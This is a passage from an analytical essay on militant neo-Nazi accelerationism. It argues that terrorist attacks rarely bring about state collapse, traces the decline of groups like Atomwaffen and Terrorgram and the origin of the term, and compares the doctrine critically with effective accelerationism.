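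Attacks on infrastructure have not caused collapse either. In December 2022 someone attacked two electrical substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power in cold weather. The county imposed a curfew and opened a shelter, and engineers restored power within four days. Whatever the attackers wanted, residents did not start fighting each other. Governments are right to worry about a much longer and wider blackout, which could be far deadlier, but it would not give neo-Nazis more support or ability to govern.

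### When violence does break up a state

Small groups have occasionally set off a collapse. In June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a 19-year-old Bosnian Serb, killed the heir to the Austrian throne in Sarajevo. The war that followed destroyed the Austrian empire, and in 1918 the South Slavs got the common state that Princip had wanted. But the great powers had already formed alliances and drawn up plans for war, so an assassination could start a war across Europe. Serbia lost perhaps a fifth of its people, and Princip died in prison before the new state existed.

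Ethnic violence can also create something close to an ethnostate. Between 1992 and 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed or drove out most of the non-Serbs in about half of Bosnia, and the Serb republic they founded still exists as part of the country. They could do this because they had an army, with heavy weapons from the former Yugoslav forces and money from the government in Belgrade.

Cooter cites data showing that people acting alone carried out 76 per cent of militant accelerationists' criminal acts since 2011. Working alone makes attackers harder to catch, because nobody else knows the plan, but it also means the movement has no force that could hold territory after a collapse. Army units, police forces or criminal gangs would be more likely to take control than militants who know each other only through Telegram.

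Much better organised terrorist groups usually fail too. In *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), Seth Jones and Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation looked at 268 groups that had stopped operating since 1968. Only 10 per cent had achieved their goals. Another 43 per cent had moved into ordinary politics, and police and intelligence agencies had broken up 40 per cent. Groups with narrow aims were more likely to reach a settlement, which is hardly possible for accelerationists because they want the government itself to collapse.

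A militant could reply that it is too early to judge, because polarisation takes decades to destroy a country. Americans do dislike the opposing party more than they used to. But militants who argue this way can count any quarrel as progress and have no way to find out that they are wrong. The argument also makes the murders look pointless by the militants' own reasoning, since polarisation has many larger causes and would have grown anyway.

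### What happened to the movement

The attacks have badly damaged the movement. Religion News Service reports that Atomwaffen had fallen apart by 2020 because of police pressure, prosecutions and internal splits. A federal judge later sentenced its founder, Brandon Russell, to 20 years for conspiring to attack the power grid around Baltimore. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think-tank, considered the Terrorgram Collective effectively defunct by the end of 2024.

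This has not got rid of the doctrine. Kriner compares names such as Atomwaffen to brands that militants can adopt and drop, so police can destroy a group without destroying the network around it. Former Atomwaffen members helped to form the National Socialist Order. Global Project Against Hate and Extremism's *New Neo-Nazi Web Forum “Fash Front” Reinvigorating Violent Accelerationist Movement* reports that a successor to the Iron March forum appeared in 2025. The same organisation's *A New Wave of Neo-Nazi Accelerationism is Rising* (2026) describes groups that are forming international alliances, spreading propaganda on TikTok and requiring recruits to commit violence before joining. Police have made arrests in Poland and Ukraine. The movement is still dangerous, but it is no closer to creating an ethnostate than it was fifty years ago.

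### Neo-Nazis who reject the strategy

Even within the Terrorgram network, some neo-Nazis called accelerationism ineffective or suspected that it was a "psyop", a plot by the authorities to discredit them. The suspicion had some basis, since the FBI did pay informants in these circles, but there is plenty of evidence that the killers meant what they wrote.

ISD's *Bridging extremes* describes a Canadian with alleged links to Atomwaffen who turned to public activism after Canada banned the group in 2021. In a blog that the media attributed to him, he argued that neo-Nazis should organise and march in public. Canadian police say many former Atomwaffen members joined the Active Clubs. These people are trying to build a movement while the present society lasts, but they have not become peaceful, and the clubs train their members to fight.

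Italy's neo-fascist bombings of the 1970s and early 1980s allow a comparison over a longer period. The worst killed 85 people at Bologna railway station in August 1980. Kriner writes that groups such as the Nuclei Armati Rivoluzionari hoped to make the government collapse so that neo-fascists could take control of the state. Noys also compares today's militants to these bombers, but describes the aim of the Italian "strategy of tension" as frightening the country into accepting authoritarian rule. The bombers achieved neither aim. Italy remained a democracy, and its courts sent many of them to prison. Politicians from the legal neo-fascist party, which took part in elections throughout, entered the government in 1994 after moderating their programme. Giorgia Meloni, who had joined the party's youth wing as a teenager, became prime minister in 2022.

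### Destruction with no order to follow

Other groups still embrace violence but no longer seek an ethnostate. No Lives Matter, an English-language offshoot of an Eastern European network called Maniac Murder Cult, calls for the destruction of humanity and accepts only members who commit real-world violence. Dutch police arrested its alleged founder in 2025. The group's members once had an alliance with 764, a network that preys on children online. In August 2026 a member of 764 received a record 77-year federal sentence, according to CBS News' *Member of online extremist network "764" gets record 77 years in prison* (2026).

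American officials call this nihilistic violent extremism. Its followers come closest to treating collapse as good in itself, though many may want status among their online friends or simply enjoy cruelty.

The two kinds of group overlap. No Lives Matter has claimed to work with a European neo-Nazi group, and Cooter reports that some school shooters in accelerationist circles expressed contempt for their own race. The overlap is less surprising if she is right that the movement values chaos above its results. An ethnostate that nobody can describe has little effect on what members do from day to day, and someone mainly interested in violence can join without wanting one.

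### Where neo-Nazis got the word

Neo-Nazis probably got the word "accelerationism" from Nick Land, at least indirectly, but the idea cannot have come from him, because Tommasi was calling for disorder when Land was about twelve. Neo-Nazis began to use the word in the late 2010s, after Land had become a leading figure in neoreaction. Neoreactionaries shared websites and readers with the alt-right, a loose far-right movement that was then growing online and included neo-Nazis. The journalist Zack Beauchamp and several other analysts think the word spread through these shared websites and readers.

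The evidence that Iron March users got the term from Land's readers is circumstantial. The dates fit and the two groups overlapped, but nobody seems to have identified who first brought it over. Evola is another possible influence. He had written of a "path of acceleration" that would use the most destructive processes of modern life for liberation, and many Iron March users admired him, so the new term would have sounded familiar. They may well have got it from Land's readers and liked it because of Evola.

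### Whether the doctrine is related to e/acc

Lê writes that militant and effective accelerationism "could not be more contradictory", because neo-Nazis want to burn down the world while e/acc supporters expect technology to bring something close to paradise. He thinks both have misunderstood Land. Noys regards them as two surviving forms of right accelerationism.

Lê describes the two movements' aims more accurately. Kriner lists capitalism among the militants' usual enemies, whereas e/acc supporters want more of it. The difference is especially clear with electricity, since militants hope for blackouts and Verdon measures progress by energy use.

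Noys has better evidence about how some of them think. Verdon and bayeslord argue that what survives competition is what the universe favours, and Verdon once said that modern life had become too easy for selection to remove bad cultures. Militants also expect the survivors of a disaster to be superior. Both groups treat survival as a sign of worth, which is a poor argument because people survive wars and market crashes for many reasons, including luck.

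But the losers in Verdon's competition are mostly companies, whose employees can find other jobs, while the militants' plan requires mass murder. Many economists and biologists with no connection to neo-Nazism have also admired competition, so a shared admiration for it is too common to show a close relationship. Someone could reject every belief that e/acc took from Land and still want faster AI, and neo-Nazis could believe everything in *Siege* without using the word "accelerationism".
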